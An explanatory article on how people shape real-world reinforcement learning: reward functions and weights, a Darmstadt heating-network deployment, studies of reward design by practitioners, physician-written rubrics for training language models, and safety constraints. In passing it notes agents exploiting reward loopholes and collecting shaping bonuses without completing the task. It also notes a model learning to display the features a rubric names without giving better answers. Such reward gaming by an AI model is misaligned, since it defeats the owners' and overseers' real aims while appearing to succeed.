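# Human experts in the deployment of reinforcement learning: objectives, demonstrations and explanations

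## Where experts enter a reinforcement-learning project

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. It became known for its use in board games, video games and simulators, where the program can make a bad move harmlessly and start again at once. In a factory, a hospital or a building, a bad move can cause harm, so people have to decide what counts as reward, what the program must never do, what it learns from before it first acts, and whether it may run at all.

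### A cooling plant as a decision problem

In the plant that cools a large office building, chillers make cold water, pumps send it round the floors, and towers on the roof give off the heat. Typically a rule-based controller runs the plant, using rules that engineers wrote by hand for when each machine starts and stops. Suppose a learned program replaces this controller and makes a decision every fifteen minutes. The reinforcement-learning program BCOOLER took over this role in trials at commercial cooling facilities.

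The state consists of the readings available at that moment: water temperatures, outdoor humidity, the time of day, and which chillers are on. The action consists of the settings the program can change, such as the target temperature of the cold water and the number of chillers running. A reward function turns what happens over the next 15 minutes into a single number, the reward. If the owner wants to save electricity, the reward could be minus the kilowatt-hours the plant used. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to maximize the total reward.

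They add up with a discount. Write r_t for the reward at step t and γ for a number between 0 and 1. The return is then

r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + …

and the algorithm looks for the policy whose return is highest on average, since weather and occupancy vary. The discount looks like a technicality, but it can decide how the plant runs. Say that cooling the building overnight takes an extra 30 kWh and saves 60 kWh twelve hours later, which is 48 steps. With γ = 0.99 the saving counts as 60 × 0.99^48, or about 37 kWh, so overnight cooling pays. With γ = 0.98 it counts as about 23 kWh, and the best policy leaves the chillers off at night. Few building managers would recognise that second decimal place as a choice about their electricity bill.

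A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. A designer can break this condition without noticing, for example by leaving outdoor humidity out of the state. The cooling towers will then seem to work well on some days and badly on others for no reason.

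The building itself determines only the transition probabilities, and nobody has to write them down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that model-based methods estimate the process from data, while model-free methods look for a good policy directly. People choose the sensors, the settings the program may change, the reward and the discount, and they find the data or build the simulator that the program learns from. Much teaching of reinforcement learning takes this work as given. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) points out that the influential textbook by Sutton and Barto does not mention human interaction.

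### The claim of 2019

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain why a method that did so well in simulation had spread so slowly to real systems. The three, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, listed nine challenges:

1. Learning offline from fixed logs of whatever controlled the system before.
2. Learning on the real system from few samples, since there is often only one such system and its time is expensive.
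3. Large and continuous ranges of states and actions, such as the many sensors and actuators in the cooling of a data centre.
4. Safety constraints that the system should never, or hardly ever, violate.
5. Conditions that the sensors miss or that drift over time, such as deposits in pipes or a pump that loses efficiency.
6. Reward functions that nobody has fully specified, or that mix several aims.
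7. Operators who want policies and actions they can understand.
8. Decisions at the speed of the system: milliseconds for a recommender, minutes for a building.
9. Delays in sensors, actuators or the reward itself.

Constraints, reward and explanation are hard to leave to a better algorithm, because they turn on what particular people want, know or will accept. The paper closes with a claim about those people. One very important part of deploying reinforcement learning, its authors wrote, is "interacting with the product owner or other human experts". The claim has three parts:

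- Experts help to formulate the right reward objectives and safety constraints.
- Experts supply demonstrations, which are recordings of someone skilled doing the task. These warm-start learning, so that it begins from something better than random behaviour.
- Experts need enough explanation of the algorithm's actions to have the confidence to deploy it.

This passage has no citations or experiments behind it and reads as a lesson from practice. The rest of the paper gives the most support to the parts about objectives and constraints. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that owners often don't have a clear idea of what they want to optimise, and that training on one metric tends to reveal others that also matter. They add that in many cases nobody specifies the safety constraints because everyone assumes them.

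The paper's conclusion says that engineers "must" get demonstrations, but the body treats them as one of several ways to learn from less data, alongside methods such as learning a model of the system. The paper's own training scheme starts from logs of the previous controller. Such logs need not involve an expert, since the plant records them during normal operation.

As for explanation, the claim as worded requires only that experts be confident enough to deploy a policy, even if they are wrong about it. A persuasive explanation of a poor policy would meet that requirement. A more useful requirement is warranted confidence, which rises and falls with how well the policy performs.

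A team of seven later turned the list into a set of experiments, presented first in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) and then in the journal version, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021). Both versions still mention the owners without a clear picture, the unstated constraints, the demonstrations as an aid to learning from less data, and the owners and operators who need reassurance. But neither repeats the closing claim that working with these people is a very important component of deployment. The omission is probably not a retraction, because the team rewrote the whole conclusion around its new benchmark.

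The benchmark does little to test the claim. The 2020 experiments cover eight of the nine challenges in simulation and leave out explainability, which the team found hard to evaluate objectively. When they combined mild versions of several challenges, one leading algorithm's average score for making a simulated humanoid walk fell from 934 to 103. Its score with a four-legged robot fell less, from 999 to 788. The combined test included delays, noise, faulty sensors and changing physics, but not safety constraints or mixed rewards. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to real systems for technical reasons, but they provide no evidence either way about product owners and experts.

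### Taylor's phases

In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) argues more broadly that people are fundamental to reinforcement learning from start to finish. He divides a project into five phases and splits the third in two.

| Phase | What people have to settle |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Whether the problem suits reinforcement learning, whether a policy could beat the existing process, and whether the gain would repay the cost |
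| 2. Formulation | Which states, actions and reward to use |
| 3. Learning | Whether to learn from old data, in a simulator or on the real system; which algorithm; how much computing time |
| 3′. Human-accelerated learning | Whether people should demonstrate, advise or give feedback, and in what form |
| 4. Deployment | Whether the policy may act in the real world, or whether the formulation needs another look |
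| 5. Maintenance | How to supervise the policy, when to retrain it, and what to change when the plant or the business changes |

Taylor also says which of five groups are useful in each phase: business staff, subject-matter experts (domain experts, who know the task itself), DevOps engineers who keep software running, machine-learning specialists, and laypeople. The machine-learning specialists work in every phase. Business staff help them identify the problem, and business staff and domain experts help them formulate it. All five groups can help speed up learning. For example, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly, and a layperson can say which of two attempts looks better. Everyone except the laypeople helps with deployment. For the learning phase itself and for maintenance, Taylor lists only one other group in each besides the specialists. That seems too few for maintenance, where his own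 questions include how to use new business knowledge and how the reward should change when the business's needs change.

This scheme starts earlier and ends later than the 2019 claim. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester start with a project already under way and stop at the decision to deploy. Their 2021 version mentions the question of when a problem suits reinforcement learning but puts it out of scope. For Taylor, that question comes first, and a wrong answer wastes all the expert help that follows.

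The split in the third phase is just as important. Taylor puts decisions that people cannot avoid under "learning" and help they could give, if they are available, under 3′. Demonstrations belong to 3′, but objectives and permission to deploy do not, because people cannot avoid deciding them. Even if a project never discusses its objective, the programmer sets one by writing the code.

Taylor argues his case without an experiment of his own, and he concedes that his questions are difficult to evaluate and even harder to benchmark. He recommends case studies of deployments that worked or failed. Even researchers who agree that people matter give the final decision to different people. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024), which Taylor co-wrote, divides a project into four phases that may be repeated: development, learning, evaluation and deployment.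 In its account, a machine-learning specialist lays the groundwork and the team defines the problem. Domain experts judge whether the policy is ready, and the customer and end-user decide where and how to use it. In the 2019 paper, by contrast, system owners grant access.

### What "reward is enough" denies

Taylor was writing against a well-known hypothesis. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, from perception to language and social intelligence, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They were arguing against the view that each ability needs its own problem formulation, such as object recognition for perception or next-word prediction for language. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) present this proposal alongside the older reward hypothesis, which concerns what goals are rather than what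 pursuing them could produce. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number.

The newer hypothesis suggests that a capable enough learner running the cooling plant, rewarded for comfort and low energy use, would learn to anticipate hot afternoons and busy Mondays without separate training in forecasting. It does not specify who decides how to weigh comfort against energy use. Later slides from McGill University, which present the paper as a thought experiment, allow for agents with different goals, such as a Go program that maximises wins and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness.

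Taylor's main objection is that a reward function has to be supplied, and at present people supply it. That is true, but it is compatible with the hypothesis, since Silver and his co-authors did not claim that a deployed system could choose its own reward. ChatGPT's developers, for example, trained it to maximise a reward, but they first had to learn that reward from human feedback, as Retzlaff and colleagues describe. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) goes further than Taylor and objects that the hypothesis overlooks assumptions designers have built into their models, without which the systems would show no intelligence. This objection challenges the hypothesis itself because, if it is right, reward alone does not account for the systems' intelligence.

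In practice, the two camps differ over whether an agent needs help with learning. If reward is enough, the agent can in principle learn without demonstrations or advice, though it will need more trials. Those extra trials may be acceptable in a simulator but often are not on a real plant. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give data-centre cooling as an example of a system with little or no tolerance for exploratory actions.

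Human help also has drawbacks. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck", in which people who watch a robot and take over when it goes wrong grow tired, react late and cost money. The paper's system, AutoSERL, aims to provide the same corrections automatically. If that approach holds up widely, it will shrink phase 3′, though somebody will still have to choose the robot's task and, judging by the title, give one demonstration.

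### Four roles with different interests

"Human experts" is a loose term for people with different jobs. The 2019 paper refers to system owners who grant access, product owners without a clear goal, operators who want explanations, and product managers who leave constraints unstated. Four roles cover most of these jobs, though in a small organisation one person may hold several.

| Role | In the office building | Contributes | Stands to lose by |
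|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner: answers for the system | Head of facilities | The objective; the decision to deploy | High bills, complaints, liability |
| Operator: runs it day to day | Technician on shift | Daily supervision; taking over when something goes wrong | Alarms that he cannot explain |
| Domain expert: knows the task | Refrigeration engineer | Constraints, choice of sensors, demonstrations | Damage that no sensor shows yet |
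| Machine-learning engineer: builds the policy | Programmer | Formulation, algorithm, tests | Too little varied data; a reward that is slow to learn from |

Competent, honest experts can want different things from the same experiment. Suppose the machine-learning engineer proposes that the policy try water temperatures the old controller never used. She has a good reason, because logs from a cautious controller cover few situations. The technician will have to answer the phone if the top floor overheats. The refrigeration engineer may know that some of those settings shorten the life of a compressor, which an electricity meter does not measure. The head of facilities sees a possible saving this year and a compressor bill that a successor might have to pay.

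The reward function creates a similar conflict. Taylor notes that it must let the program learn quickly and lead to high performance on the real-world metric. The engineer deals with the first requirement every day, while the owner is mostly concerned with the second, and a reward that is easy to learn from can diverge from what the owner cares about. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting each component of the reward separately, so that stakeholders can see the trade-offs and choose a compromise. Separate reporting does not settle whose preference prevails, but the owners' probably will where they control access to the plant.

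The people who work in the building may hold none of the four roles. A policy can keep the average temperature perfect while one corner of the top floor is far too hot. The 2019 paper advises checking performance separately for each group of users, but this protects the people in that corner only if someone who can influence the tests counts them as a group.

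## Turning what the owner wants into a reward

Suppose the head of facilities asks for a comfortable building and lower bills. No algorithm can maximise that request as it stands, so somebody has to turn it into a score for every step. People use the word "objective" for everything that comes up along the way, which makes mistakes hard to locate. Four things need separate names:

- The owner's wish is what she would like to happen, including things she has not thought to mention, such as no angry calls from the top floor.
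- The task metric is the measure by which she will judge success, for example the monthly bill and the number of hours in which any floor was above 25 °C.
- The reward function scores each step, for example as minus the cost of the last fifteen minutes, minus a penalty for each degree above 25.
- A shaping reward is an extra that an engineer adds only to speed up learning, for example a bonus for chilling a storage tank before a hot afternoon. Nobody cares about the tank for its own sake.

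The metric can leave out part of what the owner wants, and the policy that maximises the reward can differ from the one that scores best on the metric. A shaping reward can also be so large that the policy learns to collect it instead of completing the task.

Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". On that advice, the reward would be the task metric. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observe that practitioners seldom follow it. A metric that rewards only success gives a learner very little feedback, so practitioners add rewards for progress.

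Shaping need not change the task. Choose a function Φ that scores each state, say higher the colder the tank, and replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

r′ = r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Cooling the tank now earns a bonus, and letting it warm up again costs about as much. Over a whole run, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step. Only −Φ(s₀) survives, and that is the same for every policy that starts in the same state. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that in tasks without an end this kind of shaping preserves the ranking of all behaviours that share the same mix of starting states. If the starting states differ, the ranking can change. A flat bonus for each time the tank gets cold has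 no such protection, because a policy could collect it all day by warming the tank and cooling it again.

### What the weight decides

Most real rewards mix several aims, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum of sub-rewards. For a heating plant it might be

reward = −(cost + w × shortfall)

with the cost in euros and the shortfall in degree-hours below the target temperature. The weight w is then the number of euros that the owner would pay to avoid one degree-hour of cold.

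Suppose training produces two candidate policies. Policy A costs 100 a day and leaves a shortfall of 2, while policy B costs 90 and leaves a shortfall of 6. If each unit of shortfall is given a weight w, the total penalty is 100 + 2w for A and 90 + 6w for B, and the two are equal at w = 2.5. With a weight of 2, B has the lower penalty, 102 against 104. With a weight of 3, A does, 106 against 108. The weight alone determines which policy is chosen, and therefore how cold the building gets, but an engineer may have set it on the first day of the project.

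This is the practical reason for the 2019 paper's advice to report each component separately. A total of −104 could come from policy A at a weight of 2, or from a policy that costs 104 and leaves no shortfall at all. Given the components, the owner can see that B would save her 10 euros a day for 4 more degree-hours, and she can judge that trade without having heard of w. The engineer can also recompute the totals for any other weight without running the plant again. (The same breakdown can help to explain single decisions, a use that belongs with the methods of explanation.)

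An expert may not know whether the right weight is above or below 2.5, because few heating engineers have ever had to name such a number. Sometimes they can look up a price, such as a contract penalty or the value of a spoiled batch. But Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that many aims, including security of supply and wear on machines, have no direct price.

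An owner can choose between two policies more easily than she can state a weight. If she prefers A to B, her weight is above 2.5. Suppose she then sees policy C, which costs 96 euros and leaves a shortfall of 3 degree-hours. If she prefers C to A, her weight is below 4, because C saves 4 euros for one more degree-hour of shortfall. Her two answers place the weight between 2.5 and 4, and C is the best of the three policies anywhere in that range.

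The existing controller offers indirect evidence. If the engineers have long run the plant like A although they knew how to run it like B, they have in effect been paying 2.50 for each degree-hour. This inference fails if nobody considered B, or if the rules were written when gas was cheap.

A weighted sum also counts every degree-hour of shortfall equally, whatever the value of w. Suppose a tenant's contract allows a shortfall of up to 5 degree-hours, and policy D costs 94 and leaves exactly 5. Policies A, C and D meet that limit, and D is the cheapest of the three. But D beats C only if w is below 1 and beats B only if w is above 4, so no value of w selects D. An owner with a firm limit needs a constraint on the shortfall rather than a penalty.

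### The heating network in Darmstadt

One team chose such weights for a real plant at the ETA Research Factory, a testbed at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its high-temperature heating network has two units that burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler, and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. Electricity prices change through the day, so running the gas units when power is expensive and storing the heat can save money. Lademann and colleagues analyse a deployment in which a learned policy made these decisions every three minutes.

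The researchers judged the policy on five metrics that partly conflict: operating cost, security of supply, energy efficiency, wear and CO₂ emissions. Their reward combines the monetary cost of electricity, gas and maintenance with weighted penalties for temperature deviations, switching machines on, running the gas units too briefly and ending a training episode early. It has no separate term for efficiency or emissions, although gas costs cover part of both.

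Lademann and colleagues used the rule-based controller as a reference to find realistic weights for the penalties. They do not report the weights or describe an operator choosing them. The experts' judgement therefore seems to have reached the reward indirectly, through rules that engineers had written earlier for another purpose. This is a sensible starting point, but it keeps the priorities behind those rules as well as the knowledge in them.

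| | Rule-based, simulation | Learned, simulation | Rule-based, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| CO₂ (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time of gas units (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
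| Sum of reward | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

The simulation covered 90 days and the real test covered three. In simulation, the learned policy cut costs by 18% and kept the network slightly warmer. It also shortened the gas units' runs from 15.6 hours to 4.4. That is still above the manufacturer's minimum of 3 hours, but shorter runs mean more starts and more wear. The total reward still improved, so a maintenance engineer who saw only that figure would have missed the change in run length, the result most relevant to their work.

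On the real network, the learned policy cost slightly more than the old rules and left a much larger shortfall. Lademann and colleagues trace different faults to different causes, rather than blaming the weights for all of them.

The policy had the same fault in simulation and in reality. It kept the storage tank permanently active, often switched it between charging and discharging, and never used the second gas unit. This kept the network stable but did not exploit changing electricity prices. Here the researchers do partly blame the reward, because its weights, together with long delays before savings arrive, may not have encouraged planning for cost. They also blame a discount factor that undervalued the future and the lack of forecasts among the policy's inputs. A day contains 480 three-minute steps, so a saving 24 hours away would count for less than 1% of its value with γ = 0.99 and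 about 62% with γ = 0.999. Without price forecasts, the policy could not plan for tomorrow's prices, however heavily the reward weighted cost.

They blame the simulator for the drop in performance between simulation and reality. They had calibrated it on measurements from the plant, and in a two-day check it came within 6% of the measured electrical energy and 5% of the measured gas. But several of the calibrated parameters had ended up at the limits of their permitted ranges, which is a sign of errors in the model or the measurements.

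The total rewards support this division. On the real network, the old rules scored −95 and the learned policy −297, so the reward function ranked the two controllers much as an operator would. A badly designed reward would more typically give a high score to a policy that does poorly on the metrics. The size of the gap means little, since the tests lasted only three days and began from different states. This deployment is still better evidence that simulators can be misleading than that experts chose the wrong weights.

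### Trial and error by trained people

Booth and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the task metric is known exactly and the designer only has to write a reward that serves it. They first surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 had refined it by trial and error, 15 had shaped it, and 7 had seen the agent exploit a loophole in it.

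Booth and colleagues then recruited 30 people at four US research universities, mostly doctoral students, and called them experts because they had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. In the office building, these participants would have the machine-learning engineer's role, so the study does not test what a refrigeration engineer could contribute.

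The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants had about an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

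Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submissions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 for what they considered the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for the worst, being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though each number looks reasonable. Most steps at the water earned 0.3, while a trip to the food risked a long walk back at −1 a step.

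Most participants (83%) ranked the states by how good they were. But an algorithm adds rewards up, so an agent may collect more reward by staying in a mildly good state than by trying to reach an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants said anything to show they had considered this. Almost all (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn directly from the task metric.

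Booth and colleagues' other headline figure, that 68% of participants overfitted their reward to their algorithm, needs more caution. The 68% is 15 of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout. Each of the 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice when the researchers trained agents with one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a function that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm for one that scored about 1,000. But the researchers had set aside the algorithms that the participants themselves chose, and a project that will only ever use one algorithm needs a reward that works with that one.

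Few deployed systems stay unchanged for long, however, and the researchers' computer experiments suggest that a change can alter which reward functions work best. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the task metric. When they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A team that adjusts the discount on a plant should expect to check the reward again.

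Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the true problem and one to help the algorithm learn. The engineer can then experiment with the second while the owner holds them to the first. The 53% failure rate comes from a toy problem and a one-hour session, so it is weak evidence of how often industrial teams get rewards wrong. But it shows that training in reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a correct reward, even when nobody disputes the goal.

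### Checking a reward against an expert's ranking

The participants in that study could find a bad reward only by training an agent and watching what it did. Muslimani and colleagues, who include Booth and Taylor, proposed a check that needs no training. An expert ranks some recorded runs from best to worst. A program computes the return of each run under the proposed reward and ranks the runs again. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. Without ties it is

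(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. The full formula adjusts for ties. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal.

In the heating example, the owner ranked policy C first, A second and B third. A weight of 3 produces the same order, so the coefficient is 1. A weight of 1 produces B, C, A, which agrees with her on one of the three pairs and gives −0.33. A weight of 5 produces A, C, B and gives 0.33. Every weight between 2.5 and 4 gives 1, so the coefficient is useful for ruling out some weights but not for choosing one within this range.

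The 2025 study tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty. They chose the better of two reward functions for a domain expert, whose ranking of 12 runs they could consult. They chose correctly 65% of the time with only the functions and the ranking, 93% when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the rankings was added. With the coefficient, they also took about half as long on average, but that difference was not statistically significant and left out the time an expert would need to rank the runs. The main weakness is that the researchers generated the ranking from the task metric instead of asking a person, so the simulated expert never made a mistake.

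*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaced that ranking with human judgement and made the task harder. One of the researchers played the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Eleven practitioners saw 15 of those pairs and tuned the reward's eight weights from scratch. Five could see the return their weights gave each clip, and the other six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for the second group's.

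The averages are less informative than they seem because the groups were so small. The first group's standard error was also 20 points, as it would be if one person's reward worked perfectly and the other four failed completely. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but replacing a couple of participants could have changed the result. People with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, against 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues took this as a reason to stop tuning by hand, and then developed a method that learns the reward directly from the expert's choices.

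These two studies come closer than Booth's to the division of labour that Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester described, because the engineer writes the reward and somebody else says what good behaviour looks like. They suggest that comparisons are a workable way for an expert to contribute. But an expert can rank only recorded behaviours. If no clip shows a policy warming and cooling a tank all day to collect a bonus, the expert cannot rank that behaviour last. The 2025 paper therefore recommends collecting runs that differ widely. In a world of just sixteen squares, it found that 12 such runs gave much the same coefficients as 1,200.

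### Criteria written by physicians

The same weighted sum turns up in the training of language models. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and reward the model for getting it right, but it cannot check medical advice that way. One solution is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, which a domain expert can write. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward as

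reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion.

One question in their data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, which yields 780 units, 5 for recommending only about 150 units at first, and 4 for explaining that a full correction would be risky. On these three criteria alone, an answer that uses the formula correctly but recommends the full 780 units would earn 5/14, or 0.36. An answer that recommends 150 and explains why, but skips the formula, would earn 9/14, or 0.64. A language model wrote this rubric from a reference answer, and a physician might have added other criteria.

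Gunjal and colleagues measured this on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote rubrics. They used different rewards to train the same small model on about 3,500 of the conversations, then tested each trained version on 1,000 others. In the runs with rubrics, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark, a method that had done better overall than the explicit sum.

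| Source of the reward during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a language model alone | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model that saw reference answers | 35.9% |

Using a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and having physicians write it added about 3 more. Rubrics written by a language model did at least as well as the physicians' when the model could see reference answers, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a stand-in for expert guidance. If that is fair, an expert can contribute by answering the question instead of listing criteria. They also found that the choice of rubric writer matters. In a separate comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, almost as high as with the physicians'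 rubrics.

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Compute as Teacher*. They had a model write eight answers to each question, merge them into one and derive a rubric from the merged answer, with no human help. They trained three small models on such rubrics, and two of them did about as well as with physicians' rubrics. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on criteria that experts had curated and reports that its validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The study does not show how much the experts contributed, because it did not compare their criteria with anyone else's. It also used the same validation questions to pick the best version of the model.

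So the measured advantage of expert-written rubrics in training is small, and it may shrink as the models that write rubrics improve. Both experiments still scored the trained models against physicians' rubrics, so physicians decided what counted as success. *Health-SCORE* (2026) offers a cheaper alternative to human-written rubrics for training, but it also uses expert criteria for its final test. In the terms of the heating plant example, a language model can help write the reward function, but experts still define the task metric in these studies.

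The weights mattered surprisingly little. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked some criteria as essential and others as optional, the score was 38.8%, against 37.2% with the labels. This is probably because weights matter less when the aims don't compete. A good medical answer can meet most of its criteria at once, whereas a heating plant has to use more energy to provide more warmth.

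The wording of a criterion may matter more. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion too vague to apply without further judgement. A physician who writes it may know what she means, but the model learns from how the judge interprets it. *Health-SCORE* warns of a related risk, that a model may learn to display the features a rubric mentions without giving better answers.

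## Stating safety constraints that a policy can obey

An owner with a firm limit, such as the 5 degree-hours of shortfall in the tenant's heating contract, can state it directly in a constrained Markov decision process. This adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary process and puts a cap on each:

maximise R(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ V₁, C₂(π) ≤ V₂, …

Here R(π) is the average return of policy π, C₁(π) is how much of the first cost the policy incurs, and V₁ is the cap on that cost. "Cost" is a technical term for anything the owner wants to limit. In the heating plant, the shortfall is the cost, while the gas bill stays in the reward.

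The owner now supplies a cap of 5 degree-hours, which she can read off the contract, instead of a weight in euros per degree-hour. She still has to say what the cap applies to. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) distinguishes caps on an average total, caps on the probability of a bad total, and caps that hold at every step. The choice can change which policy is the cheapest that complies. Policy B cost 90 euros a day and left a shortfall of 6, C cost 96 and left 3, and D cost 94 and left 5. If the cap applies to each day separately, D is the cheapest policy that complies. If it applies to the monthly average, the plant can run B on two days out of three and C on the third. The average shortfall is then exactly 5 and the average cost is 92 euros, which is cheaper than D, but the shortfall exceeds 5 on the days the plant runs B.

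Most algorithms for constrained problems cap the average cost across runs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call such a cap soft, because some runs may exceed it as long as others stay far enough below. A soft cap may suit a monthly energy budget, but it would not suit Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty, since power left over from nine trips doesn't help on the tenth. Algorithms often discount costs as well as rewards, so a cold floor tomorrow counts less toward the cap than a cold floor today, although few tenants would expect their contract to treat the two days differently.

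### Limits on actions and limits on readings

Limits on actions are easy to enforce. If no chiller may have a target temperature above 42 °F, the program excludes higher settings and cannot break the rule. Suppose instead that the water in the supply pipe must stay at or below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes. The program sets the chillers and pumps, but the water temperature also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building. The program therefore needs a model to predict the temperature for each possible action, and it can keep the water within the limit only as reliably as the model predicts.

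Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, describe the same split in electricity grids. Keeping a generator within its output range is straightforward, but keeping the resulting voltages and line flows safe is the main difficulty because the grid responds nonlinearly to actions. They add that even a method with a mathematical guarantee may break a limit on a real grid if the guarantee relies on an inaccurate simulator.

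### Penalties, filters, fallbacks and budgets

The simplest way to handle a limit is to put it back into the reward as a penalty for each violation. This works if the penalty per unit of violation is above what optimisation theory calls the shadow price, the reward lost by tightening the limit by one unit. If the penalty is lower, the best policy breaks the limit.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared constraints with penalties in simulated commercial buildings. Their controllers used a model of the building to calculate the effects of each action, and differed only in how they treated comfort. One had to keep every zone within its comfort band, and the others were penalized for leaving it. The score combines discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and lower is better.

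| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

An engineer tuning on the training scenarios would choose a penalty weight of 10,000, which did slightly better there than the hard constraint. In the new buildings, the same weight did 3.9% worse than the hard constraint because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. It did 11.6% worse in Phoenix and no worse in Denver. A weight of 100,000 was safe everywhere, but only because it had the same effect as the hard constraint. A penalty works better when the owner values comfort at less than it costs to provide. When Chen and colleagues rescored the runs with a very low value on comfort, the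 best penalty beat the hard constraint by 28%.

*CSPO* (2026) warns that when a policy has to learn from experience, very large weights can make learning unstable and the resulting policy too cautious. The Lagrangian method instead adjusts the weight during training, raising it while violations exceed the cap and lowering it when they fall below. Another alternative is to replace each action the policy proposes with the nearest one that a model predicts to be safe.

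Chen and colleagues also compared these methods with a fixed penalty in reinforcement learning. The policy with corrected actions met the comfort requirement from the start, but it deteriorated with long training, and the policy with the adjusted weight overtook it. The policy trained with the fixed penalty did not learn to meet the requirement, even though the reward reflected the owner's priorities correctly, with a penalty weight about four times the shadow price measured on the training scenarios. The ranking is provisional because the comparison used only two or three training runs per method and four test scenarios.

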